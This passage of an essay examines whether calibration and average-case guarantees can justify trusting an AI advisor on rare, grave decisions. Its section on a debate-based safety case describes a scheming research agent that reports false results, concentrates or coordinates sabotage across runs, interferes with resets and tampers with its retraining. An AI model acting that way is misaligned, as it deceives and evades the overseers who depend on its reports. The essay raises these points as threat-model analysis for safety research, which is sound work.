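The length of the record is a more serious obstacle. Collina and colleagues give a method for making a party conversation-calibrated, and T of order 1/(ε⁶δ³) is enough for the theorem's guarantee to hold. With the constant set to 1, the same targets would take a billion days, and 10,000 days would secure agreement only within about 30 points on about half of the days. These lengths are sufficient for the worst possible sequence of cases, and ordinary cases may need far fewer days. Still, a record of 10,000 outcomes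 is not enough by itself to justify applying the theorem to an advisor.

### Exchanging recommendations

A launch committee is more likely to exchange a "go" or "no-go" than a probability. In a second version of the protocol, each party states only the action it thinks best. They stop when each party, using its own forecast, expects the other's action to have a payoff within ε of the best action's. Payoffs again range from 0 to 1.

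The forecasts behind the recommendations then need to be right only on average over the days that led to the same pair of recommendations, which is a form of decision calibration. Suppose the model recommends waiting and the doctor replies by recommending surgery, because she expects its payoff to be at least ε higher. Over all such days, the average payoff from operating is at least ε higher than from waiting. Every round of lasting disagreement therefore raises the average payoff, which can't exceed 1.

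Because the gain per round is now proportional to ε instead of ε², agreement takes at most about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for the earlier targets. The record can also be shorter, with a sufficient length on the order of 1/(ε²δ²) times the fifth power of the number of actions and the cube of the number of possible outcomes. With two actions, two outcomes and the constant set to 1, that is about 2.6 million days, down from a billion but still far more than any committee will see.

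The probability version also extends to panels of n members, which reach agreement in at most 2n/(ε²δ) rounds. It is enough for conversation calibration to hold in both directions between one member and each of the others.

### Agreeing is not the same as pooling information

Two parties can agree on a probability without using all the information they have between them. Suppose an event happens exactly when two fair coins land on different sides, and each party sees a different coin. Both say 50% and the conversation ends at once, although they could have predicted the outcome with certainty by sharing what they saw.

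Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, work out when agreement does pool the parties' information. They require more of each party than conversation calibration. They compare the speaker's forecasts with a fixed class of prediction rules that use only the speaker's own observations. Over the days with the same pair of successive forecasts, no rule in that class may have a lower squared error than the speaker's forecasts.

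They also need the information to be divided so that whenever some rule using both parties' observations predicts better than a constant forecast, some rule using only one party's observations does too, if only slightly. The two coins violate this condition because neither coin helps on its own. When the condition holds, the final forecasts do as well as the best rule on the combined observations, apart from an average gap that vanishes as T grows. Linear rules with bounded weights satisfy the condition, so the parties can match the best such rule without seeing each other's data.

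Collina and colleagues prove that this kind of approach needs the condition. They also show that the conversation is necessary. In one of their examples, the best forecast from each party's own data is linear, and so is the best forecast from all the data, but no way of combining the two separate forecasts matches the forecast from all the data.

### No shared prior, no inspection, no stable world

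The idea that honest reasoners should converge is much older. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfect Bayesians with the same prior must hold the same probability for an event once each one's probability is common knowledge. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that they can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages. Both results require the parties to start from the same correct probability distribution and update it without error, which no one can do for a case as complicated as a hospital patient's.

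Collina and colleagues obtain the same rate from conditions that an ordinary algorithm can satisfy. Their method does not change the model's opening forecast. For each later round and each range of numbers the doctor might just have stated, it runs a separate copy of a calibration algorithm on the days when the doctor's number fell in that range. It treats the model as a black box, so nobody has to know why the model gave its opening forecast. The cases also don't have to come from a stable distribution, because the calibration algorithm works on any sequence of outcomes.

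Correcting a model in this way need not reduce its accuracy. In their tutorial, Collina and colleagues describe a 2023 result called "calibeating", in which a corrected forecaster's squared error is lower than the original's by at least the original's calibration error.

Transcripts are enough to check the condition. If forecasts are rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 121 possible pairs of opening forecast and first reply. If 10,000 conversations were spread evenly across them, each pair would occur about 83 times, which gives a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points for a 50% forecast. Later rounds would have fewer cases, since many conversations would already have ended.

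The check matters most for the human. The algorithm can make the model conversation-calibrated, but the theorem also requires the doctor to be, and badly calibrated replies from her can undo the gains from the model's replies. A doctor who has thousands of these conversations can find out whether she meets this requirement, but a minister who signs one treaty cannot. Defenders of the approach could fairly answer that the minister has to rely on somebody's probability, and that very few human experts have 10,000 resolved forecasts.

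Collina and colleagues have a theorem for a single decision, but it relies on the old assumptions that both parties are Bayesians and share the same correct prior. On one case drawn from that prior, they agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ after at most 3/(ε²δ) messages. The proof extends the single case to an endless series of cases drawn from the same prior. Correct Bayesians are conversation-calibrated, so all but a small fraction of their conversations in the series are short. The conversations are statistically alike, so the first is as likely to be short as any other.

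That requirement is hard to meet for the thirteenth grave decision. The advisor and the committee would both need a correct probability distribution over treaties, launches and deployments, and if they had one, they would hardly need to audit the advisor.

### Calibration against an adversary

The claim that a forecaster can be calibrated even in an unstable world comes from a game between a forecaster and an adversary. In each round, the forecaster states a probability while the adversary picks the outcome. The adversary knows all past forecasts and outcomes but not the current forecast. A forecaster that is calibrated against every such adversary is calibrated however the outcomes arise.

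An adversary can force a high ECE on a forecaster who follows a fixed, predictable rule. The adversary works out the next forecast, then makes it rain if that forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 points, always in the same direction for a given forecast value. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising. Their bound on the total error, which is ECE multiplied by the number of forecasts T, grows as $T^{2/3}$, so the average error per forecast shrinks to zero as T grows.

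Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Suppose a forecaster makes T forecasts using m evenly spaced probabilities. Rounding to these values adds an error of up to about T/m. If all the values are used equally often, chance adds about √(T/m) at each, or √(mT) in total. The two errors are equal when m is about the cube root of T, and each is then about $T^{2/3}$.

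Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) improved that bound after more than two decades, in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, by studying how a forecaster can repair its record. If it has rained too often on the days with a 60% forecast, the forecaster can say 60% on a day when rain is less likely than that, which shrinks the surplus. They model this repair process as a game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell. The other erases any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right, then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The surviving signs represent errors that the forecaster had no chance to repair.

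They proved that the exponent can be brought below 2/3, but did not work out by how much. Zhang then found a version that a computer can run in reasonable time. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson proved the first explicit exponent, 0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. Dagan and colleagues proved that an adversary can always force a total error of order $T^{0.54389}$. With constants set to 1 and T = 10,000, these bounds put the best possible average error between 0.015 and 0.045.

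### Two measures with a settled rate

Part of the difficulty is that ECE treats 60.1% and 60.2% as unrelated forecasts. Two other measures don't. One is the distance from calibration, which Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. The table below gives it as a total over the record, not as an average. The other is smooth calibration error,

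$$\text{smCE} = \max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t).$$

An auditor gives each forecast value a weight f between −1 and 1, chosen to make the total weighted error as large as possible. If she can choose each weight freely within that range, the result is the classical total error. For smooth calibration error, the weights of two forecast values may differ by no more than the values themselves do, so opposite errors at neighbouring values largely cancel.

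| Total error over T forecasts | Best known guarantee | What an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (T × ECE) | order $T^{0.66294}$ | order $T^{0.54389}$ |
| Distance from calibration | 2√T + 1 | order √T |
| Smooth calibration error | order √T | 9√T/155 |

*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (2024) gives a simple algorithm that achieves the guarantee of 2√T + 1. The forecaster uses a grid of probabilities spaced 1/√T apart. For each probability, it keeps a running total of forecast minus outcome over the rounds in which it gave that forecast. It then finds two neighbouring probabilities, the lower with a total of zero or less and the upper with a total of zero or more, and forecasts either one. Such a pair always exists because the total at 0% can never be positive and the total at 100% can never be negative.

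When the outcome arrives, the forecaster records the forecast at the upper value if the event happened and at the lower value otherwise. Either entry pushes that value's balance back towards zero by at most 1, so no balance goes beyond 1 in either direction. The grid has √T + 1 values, so the recorded forecasts have a total error of at most √T + 1. Each stated forecast is at most one grid step from the recorded one, which adds at most √T, for a total of at most 2√T + 1. The algorithm needs no randomness and no knowledge of the subject.

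Proving that no forecaster can keep its distance from calibration below order √T was harder than it looks, because fair coin flips don't force a distance that large. If a forecaster always says 50%, its running surplus, the sum of outcomes minus forecasts, drifts to about √T by chance over T flips. But Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, found that the forecaster can shrink the surplus by shading its forecasts, saying 51% for a while after too many heads. This keeps the distance down to a power of the logarithm of T. The best adversary they could find forced a distance of only order $T^{1/3}$.

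In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (November 2026), Ji and Gu closed the gap with an adversary that turns shading into a detectable error. They developed some of the proof's ideas with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Their adversary sets the chance of the next event according to the running surplus. If events have been more frequent than forecast, the chance rises above 50%, and the forecaster has to state a probability higher than that chance to reduce the surplus. If events have been less frequent than forecast, the chance falls below 50%, and the forecaster has to go lower still. The forecasts become too extreme in both directions, and an auditor can detect this overconfidence with the weights f(p) = ½ − p.

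When a forecaster says a fair coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, the forecast adds an average of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the auditor's total. When the true chance is 60% and the forecaster says 61%, the same one-point error adds an average of 0.11 × 0.01 = 0.0011, eleven times as much.

If the forecaster does not shade its forecasts, the surplus eventually reaches √T/3, and the adversary then repeats whichever outcome keeps the surplus there. Whatever the forecaster does, its expected smooth calibration error is at least 9√T/155, or about 0.058√T. Ji and Gu prove the same bound for an adversary that knows the forecaster's method but fixes every outcome in advance, so the bound holds even when outcomes do not react to the forecasts.

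### What a forecaster can guarantee and what an auditor can measure

The forecaster's average error shrinks as one over the square root of T, faster than the cube-root rate at which an auditor can estimate ECE, but the two rates measure different things. The forecaster's rate bounds the error of the record it produces. If it runs the simple algorithm for 10,000 rounds, its average distance from calibration will be at most 0.0201, whatever happens. Anyone who trusts the proof and the code knows this before the first outcome arrives. The bound applies to the whole record and does not determine how large the error is on any few days.

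An auditor usually wants to know about cases outside the record, so she has to assume that they come from the same source as the recorded ones and allow for chance. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), a sample of order N/ε² is enough to bring the measured distance within ε of the true one, where N is the number of distinct inputs the model can receive. With a thousand possible inputs, an ε of 0.02 and the constant set to 1, that means 2.5 million outcomes, compared with 2,500 for the yes-or-no test of the distance. If every treaty and every launch counts as a new input, N has no useful limit.

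The difference also affects how much an auditor can learn about the advisor from a good record. If the developers wrapped the advisor in a calibration algorithm, its distance from calibration was certain to be small, even if its forecasts contained no information about delivery dates or software faults. The auditor would then learn more from its squared error, which no algorithm can keep low without information about the cases. If the advisor reached its ECE of 0.02 without such an algorithm, the 10,000 outcomes are evidence about its judgement, at least on questions like the ones it answered.

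## The case that average guarantees do not protect grave decisions

An average error can be small even when a few errors are enormous, as long as nearly all the others are negligible. Critics of relying on a long track record object that its guarantees cover only the average, so they don't rule this out. An advisor could make its enormous errors on treaties, launches and deployments, and its record on delivery dates and sales figures would still look excellent.

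### Room for twelve reversals

Suppose the advisor has the guarantee from *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration*. Over its 10,012 forecasts, the total distance from calibration is then at most about 201.

Changing one forecast raises this distance by at most the size of the change. Moving a forecast from 3% to 97% changes it by 0.94, and no forecast can change by more than 1. Reversing the advice on all twelve grave decisions would therefore add at most 12 to the distance, about 6% of the allowance. If the distance was 189 before the reversals, the record would still satisfy the guarantee afterward.

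The advisor's expected calibration error (ECE) would barely move either. An ECE of 0.02 over 10,000 routine forecasts is a total error of 200. Twelve reversed forecasts add at most 12, which raises the ECE over all 10,012 to no more than 0.0212. If the advisor uses ten probabilities about equally often, chance alone moves the ECE by more than this increase of 0.0012.

Collecting more routine forecasts makes it easier for a few large errors to fit within the guarantee, because the total error allowed grows even as the average allowed per forecast shrinks. With a million forecasts, the limit on the total is 2,001, and twelve reversals use 0.6% of it. The limit is below 12 only for a record of 30 forecasts or fewer. A better algorithm might lower these figures, but Ji and Gu proved that none can stop the total from growing in proportion to √T in the worst case.

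### The days that the agreement theorem leaves out

The agreement theorem of Collina and colleagues has a similar gap. It exempts a fraction δ of days and does not limit which days those are. The twelve grave decisions are about 0.12% of the advisor's record, so any δ above 0.12% could exempt all of them.

The table shows how the theorem's bounds grow as δ shrinks, with ε fixed at 10 percentage points. The last two columns use the bounds of 1/(ε²δ) rounds and, with the constant set to 1, 1/(ε⁶δ³) days.

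| Exempt share δ | Exempt days in 10,012 | Grave decisions certain to be covered | Rounds of conversation | Days of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,001 | 0 | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 10¹² |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.01% | 1 | 11 | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ |

At δ = 0.1%, again in the worst case, a committee would need a record of nearly three trillion years and would then have to exchange 100,000 forecasts about one treaty. Even then, the theorem would be certain to cover only two of the twelve decisions.

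Waiting for more data doesn't help if grave decisions stay rare. Suppose there are only ever twelve. Each time the number of days doubles, their share halves, so δ has to halve too, which makes the sufficient record length eight times as long.

### Do errors gather on grave decisions?

So far the argument shows only what the guarantees permit. If the twelve grave decisions were a random draw from the 10,012, the advisor's average error on them would be about the same as on the rest, apart from chance variation. With δ at 10%, the agreement theorem would fail to cover about one of the twelve, and the chance of it failing to cover all twelve would be about one in a trillion. The objection has force only if the advisor tends to make larger errors on graver decisions.

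There are reasons to expect errors to concentrate in grave decisions. An advisor gets less practice on rare questions. In the agreement protocol, the exempt days are those on which two informed parties keep disagreeing, which seems likelier for an unprecedented treaty than for the thousandth delivery date. The record is too short to confirm this, because twelve outcomes can reveal only extreme errors.

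Engineers who deal with catastrophic failures do not assume that a good average rules them out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that ordinary AI evaluations reward better averages and rarely reward an exhaustive search for rare failures. The paper contrasts this with aircraft certification, which aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. That figure is a target for the safety argument, not a measured rate. By the rule of three, confirming it by measurement would take about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophe.

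### A few severe mistakes or many small ones

In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from the results of its own choices, regret is the total shortfall against the best possible choices. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) object that a bound on regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. Their example is an algorithm that chooses drug treatments. If giving a patient the worst treatment adds 1 to the regret and giving the best adds 0, a regret of 100 over 10,000 patients could mean that every patient had a minor side effect that added 0.01, or that 100 patients got the worst treatment.

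The bound also keeps growing with the number of patients, as it must for any algorithm that continues to explore. An algorithm with the best possible regret bound can therefore give the worst treatment infinitely often, provided it does so at ever longer intervals.

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee called Uniform-PAC (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"). With high probability, it limits the number of mistakes of every size at once. If the limit on mistakes larger than ε is 1/ε², for example, there can be at most 100 mistakes larger than 0.1 and at most 4 larger than 0.5, however long the algorithm runs. They also give an algorithm that achieves such a limit, although the limit grows with the number of situations and actions.

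This is much better protection than a regret bound, but all four large mistakes could still involve treaties. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a Uniform-PAC algorithm can still make a very bad choice in some late round, because the guarantee limits how many bad choices there are and not when they occur. The paper proposes bounding the loss in each round instead, which would be the right kind of guarantee for grave decisions. But Dann and colleagues assume that every episode comes from the same environment with the same odds, and their guarantee depends on the algorithm learning through repetition, which is not possible with the first treaty of its kind.

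### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a guarantee about the total is enough in low-stakes situations, which he defined as those where nobody cares much about any small number of an AI system's decisions, only about its average behaviour over a long time. Others have since built on this idea. The advisor's forecasts count as decisions in this sense, since people act on them.

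Two quantities make the idea precise. The first, ρ, is the largest difference that any single decision can make to total expected utility, assuming that the system behaves well ever after. The second, k, is the delay before retraining: the developers can train the system on everything up to one decision before it has to make the decision k steps later. The goal is that over T decisions, the system's total utility falls short of an aligned model's by at most

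$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}).$$

A trained system will sooner or later meet questions unlike those it trained on, and may handle them badly. In a low-stakes setting, its developers don't need to foresee those questions, because they can collect the new cases and retrain the system to stop the mistakes. Each mistake does at most ρ damage, and about k of them can occur before retraining takes effect, so one flaw can do roughly ρk damage in total.

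The √T comes from the theory of online learning. After each decision, a standard training method moves the model's settings a small step η in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Let D be the distance from the initial settings to good ones, and let G be the most that the loss can change per unit of movement. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, the total regret is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}.$$

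The first term grows when the model adjusts too slowly, and the second grows when it overreacts to each case. They balance at η = D/(G√T), where the sum is DG√T. The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so it does not cover them. Christiano acknowledged this but thought it reasonable to expect a similar bound. He also assumed a training objective that scores each decision correctly, which is the part of the problem he wanted to isolate.

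Suppose the advisor makes 10,000 routine decisions worth up to $10,000 each, and its developers retrain it every ten decisions. With the constant set to 1, the bound is $10,000 × 10 × 100, or $10 million, against a total of $100 million at stake. If the advisor also handles one treaty worth $10 billion, then ρ, the largest loss from any one decision, rises to $10 billion, and the bound becomes $10 trillion. That is about a thousand times everything at stake, so the guarantee no longer rules out any outcome.

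More generally, let one decision carry a share s of the total value V. Then ρ is at least sV, and the bound exceeds V as soon as

$$s > \frac{1}{k\sqrt{T}}.$$

With 10,000 decisions and retraining after every one, a single decision carrying 1% of the value is enough for the bound to guarantee nothing. If retraining takes ten decisions, 0.1% is enough. Retraining after the treaty fails would improve the advice on the next treaty but would not undo the loss.

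Christiano chose the low-stakes setting as a clean subproblem, not as a description of the world. It separates finding a good objective from making a system reliable in situations nobody anticipated. It is certainly no harder than the full problem, so a research team that can't solve it won't solve the full problem either. The low-stakes assumption is about the decisions a system faces, not the system itself, so assuming a well-behaved AI isn't enough to satisfy it. It requires, for instance, that no AI can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own retraining.

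### A safety case that needs low stakes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what happens when someone builds on the assumption. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs, written at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. To prevent this, the developers train it by debate: two AI systems argue about an answer, and the training rewards whichever one a simulated human judge favours. The developers would have to defend four claims:

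1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below some limit ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The first two claims establish an average guarantee, and the fourth is that this guarantee is enough. To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues confine the agent to a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. A separate checking process puts the paper through several debates and rejects it if it fails any of them.

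Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as it could be, since nobody knows which errors the human judgements miss. They argue that effective sabotage would take some number Z of bad actions, more than the agent can manage in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and Z is 10. If errors were independent, about one run in ten million would contain ten or more errors. If Z were 1, sabotage would be possible in 63% of runs.

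But a scheming agent's errors would not be independent. Over a hundred such runs, an average error rate of 0.1% allows a hundred bad actions, and the agent could save ten of them for a single run. It could also spread them out so that they do harm only together. Buhl and colleagues say the argument works only if separate runs cannot coordinate. They concede that an agent might interfere with the resets meant to prevent coordination, or that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

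They also adapt Christiano's bound to a system that debate has trained imperfectly:

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T).$$

The new term grows in proportion to T, so its average per decision never shrinks. With k = 1 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms are equal at 10,000 decisions. At a million, the new term is ten times the old one. Continued training cannot remove mistakes that the debate judges fail to recognise.

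In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late when one error is already a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes. They hope to let the system propose many candidate actions and train it on those before it carries out any, which might make the third claim hold but only part of the fourth. They also hope that a system proven to err rarely is probably well-intentioned in general, or that people make fewer mistakes when judging the most severe errors, so that the remaining errors are mostly harmless. They are far from confident in either.

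In an online discussion of the sketch, its lead author, posting as Marie_DB, called the low-stakes claim the sketch's "weakest part" and a stop-gap. She thought the sketch gave too little weight to the chance that the restrictions would fail, for instance because the agent persuaded people to relax them or tampered with its own retraining. She was still fairly hopeful that, for a period, other safeguards could handle those dangers while debate caught subtler sabotage.

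### Harms that add up and decisions that come apart

Defenders of averages can reply that much of what matters builds up over many uses rather than depending on a single dramatic decision. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive risks, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity's prospects, with accumulative ones. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives examples such as flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy, which can build up through everyday use even if no single exchange clearly breaks a rule. If the total harm is the sum of many small harms, it equals the average harm per use times the number of uses, so a bound on the average is the right tool.

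The number of uses still matters. A system that fails once in 100,000 answers fails 10,000 times a day if it gives a billion answers a day. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may be inadequate partly for this reason, and adds that failures can spread through replication and interaction between systems. If one failure makes others more likely or worse, multiplying the average by the number of answers no longer gives the total.

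An average is also only as reliable as the outcomes recorded in it. If people rate a flattering answer as helpful, the record counts it as a success. Christiano himself warned that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong. Even if safeguards split every large change into tiny steps over thousands of days, conditions could gradually get worse if people didn't understand the effects of those steps.

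The other reply is that a grave decision need not stay in one piece. Governments can carry out an arms treaty in stages, and a company can release a system to a few users first. Christiano's bound gives a rough idea of how much splitting would help. Divide a decision into m equal steps, each worth 1/m of the whole, and treat them as a sequence of their own. With the constant set to 1, the possible shortfall as a share of the whole value is

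$$\frac{1}{m}\times k\sqrt{m} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Reducing the possible shortfall to 10% takes 100 steps if the advisor can learn from each step before the next, and 10,000 if feedback arrives ten steps late. A treaty with ten stages and immediate feedback would still leave a possible shortfall of 32%. Some decisions can barely be divided into steps. A crewed launch can follow uncrewed tests, but the first crew to fly takes the whole risk at once.

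Splitting can also leave a grave decision at the end. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan to have AI agents do most of the research on making their successors safe. The research consists of many experiments and papers, and in most fields later work would expose mistakes in earlier work. But here all of it feeds into one safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If that estimate is too high, the developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

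The assessment can be wrong even if every paper is sound within its stated uncertainty. Suppose ten papers each support the system's safety, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if they all depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be misleading if it were, that chance is at least one in twenty. Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems that do research are especially prone to such shared errors because they share weights, training data and training methods.

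## The case for weighting errors by what is at stake

Twelve reversed forecasts barely change the advisor's expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE counts every forecast equally. Under one proposal, the auditor still averages the errors but weights each one by what is at stake, so a mistake about one treaty can count as much as mistakes about thousands of delivery dates.

Let case t have forecast $p_t$, outcome $y_t$ and weight $w_t$, where the weight is the stake. For each probability $q_i$ that the advisor uses, the auditor adds up the weighted gaps between forecast and outcome and takes the size of the total. She then adds these sizes together and divides by the total weight:

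$$\text{weighted ECE} = \frac{1}{\sum_t w_t}\sum_i\left|\sum_{t:\,p_t=q_i} w_t\,(q_i-y_t)\right|.$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary ECE. The technical literature often uses "weighted calibration error" differently. In Gopalan and Hu's survey, for example, the weights depend only on the forecast, and the auditor searches a family of weights for those that maximize the error. Stakes weights are instead assigned to each case and stay fixed.

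Suppose the advisor gives a 10% chance of failure in all 10,012 cases. Of the 10,000 routine cases, 1,000 fail, as forecast, but six of the twelve grave cases also fail. The forecasts imply 1,001.2 failures and 1,006 occur, so the ordinary ECE is 4.8/10,012, or 0.0005. If each routine case has a weight of 1 and each grave case a weight of 10,000, the total weight is 130,000. The forecasts imply that failures will account for 13,000 of that weight, but they account for 61,000, so the weighted ECE is 48,000/130,000, or 0.37.

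The 2e guarantee also holds for the weighted error if the payoffs in each case scale in proportion to its weight. An action's total payoff among cases with the same forecast then depends on the weighted frequency of failure, so the earlier proof applies with that frequency in place of the unweighted one. Someone who follows the advisor therefore loses at most twice the weighted ECE, as a share of everything at stake. In the example, that limit is 74%. The ordinary ECE gives a limit of 0.1%, but only if a treaty and a delivery date count as equally important.

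### How many cases remain

Weighting makes the audit noisier. Suppose the cases all have the same correct probability p and independent outcomes. The weighted frequency of failure then has variance $p(1-p)\sum w_t^2/(\sum w_t)^2$, while an unweighted frequency from n cases has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The two are equal when n is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision as the weighted cases. For the advisor's record, it is 130,000² / (10,000 + 12 × 10,000²), or about 14.

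| Weight of each grave case | Grave cases' share of the total weight | Effective sample size | Standard error for a 3% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10,012 | 0.17 points |
| 10 | 1.2% | 9,144 | 0.18 points |
| 100 | 11% | 965 | 0.55 points |
| 1,000 | 55% | 40 | 2.7 points |
| 10,000 | 92% | 14 | 4.5 points |
| 100,000 | 99% | 12 | 4.9 points |

Most of the precision is lost while the grave cases still hold little of the total weight. When they hold a tenth of it, the effective sample size has already fallen by about nine tenths. With a weight of 10,000, the standard error for a 3% forecast is larger than the forecast.

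The effective sample size is 14 rather than 12 because the routine cases hold a thirteenth of the weight and add almost no noise. Those cases provide no extra information about treaties or launches, and an auditor who forgets this could raise the number by collecting more routine forecasts. With a million of them, the effective sample size would be about 1,044, but only because the same twelve grave cases would then hold just 11% of the weight.

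Weighting therefore focuses the audit on the errors that matter most and shows how little evidence there is about them, but it adds no evidence. The unweighted audit is far more precise only because it mostly measures errors on low-stakes decisions.

### Who sets the weights

The choice of weights can change an audit's result. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tests AI models that answer questions about medical images and may decline some of them. A language model drafted three tiers of harm for the types of question, and the researchers reviewed the tiers. They measured the largest share of the weighted workload that a model could answer while keeping its weighted error rate within 20%. On one dataset, replacing equal weights with weights of 1, 3 and 9 for the three tiers roughly halved that share for every method. On another, steeper weights raised it slightly. The ranking of the methods hardly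 changed, so the weights mattered less for choosing between models than for deciding how far to rely on any of them.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) combines three kinds of failure into one score for AI systems that judge the safety of other AI systems. It acknowledges that its default weights are based on a prior view of how serious each failure is, and that other uses may need other weights. It also reports the three components separately, so that users can reweight them without repeating the test. An auditor of the advisor could do the same by publishing every forecast with its outcome and stakes. That would be useful where people disagree about the stakes, as a company deploying an AI system and the people the system might harm probably would.

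Priorities can also change after training. A hospital might start by minimising diagnostic errors and later prioritise high-risk patients. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adapts a human-AI collaboration to such changes without retraining, if the new objective belongs to a family chosen beforehand.

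The weights have to be set before anyone knows the outcomes. With only twelve grave decisions, lowering the weight of one failed treaty afterwards could make a bad record look acceptable.

### Scoring only the disasters

Weights can also depend on the outcomes without anyone intending it. If auditors weighted each decision by the loss it actually caused, a treaty that held would get zero weight because it caused no loss, and the audit would count only failures.

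Even a milder version rewards exaggeration. Suppose each failure gets a weight of w and each success a weight of 1. Among cases with a true risk of p, failures then make up this share of the weight:

$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

If p is 3% and w is 100, the share is 76%, so a forecast of 76% would look perfectly calibrated and an honest forecast of 3% would look badly calibrated.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and simulated it. Each simulated outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster states the predictable part, while an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the average squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower average, 1.61 against 2.12.

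Public judgement of forecasters often works this way. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes a doomsayer who predicts a financial crisis every year. Nobody notices in good years, but when a crisis comes, the doomsayer gets television interviews and sells books. The paper's supermarket example shows that even a perfect forecast can look biased when cases are grouped by outcome. If an item sold nothing on some day, its sales forecast must have been too high, because a forecast of average sales can't be below zero.

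The remedy is to group cases by the advisor's forecast and weight them by the potential loss, as estimated at the time. A treaty then has the same weight whether it holds or collapses.

For forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of casualties, statisticians have scores that emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. The forecaster states a probability F(z) that the outcome y will be at most z, for every threshold z. The score is

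$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. This is a sum of Brier scores in which high thresholds can count for more. The weight depends on the threshold and not on what happened, so an honest forecast still has the best expected score. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score put the perfect forecaster back ahead of the extremist.

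Another way to emphasise extremes is to score only how severe the forecaster expected a disaster to be if one occurred. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) point out in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* that such a score cannot distinguish between two forecasters who agree about severity but disagree about how likely a disaster is. It must be paired with a second score for the probability.

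These weighted scores also add no evidence. Lerch and colleagues tested how often various scores told a correct forecast from one with the wrong tails, using samples with an average of five outcomes in the extreme region. The unweighted logarithmic score did at least as well as the weighted ones, and often much better for the rarest extremes. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about statistical tests, explains why. When one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities the forecasts gave to all the outcomes, which is nearly what the unweighted logarithmic score does.

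### Errors that would change a decision

An auditor needs fewer outcomes if she ignores errors that would not change a decision. Suppose a committee will go ahead whenever the risk of failure is below 10%, and the advisor estimates the risk at 3%. If the true risk is 6%, the advisor's error does not affect the decision. The auditor needs about 58 comparable outcomes to tell 3% from 10%, but about 260 to tell 3% from 6%. If the committee's limit is 4%, however, she needs about 2,000 to tell 3% from 4%. The reduction therefore depends on how far the advisor's estimate is from the point where the decision would change.

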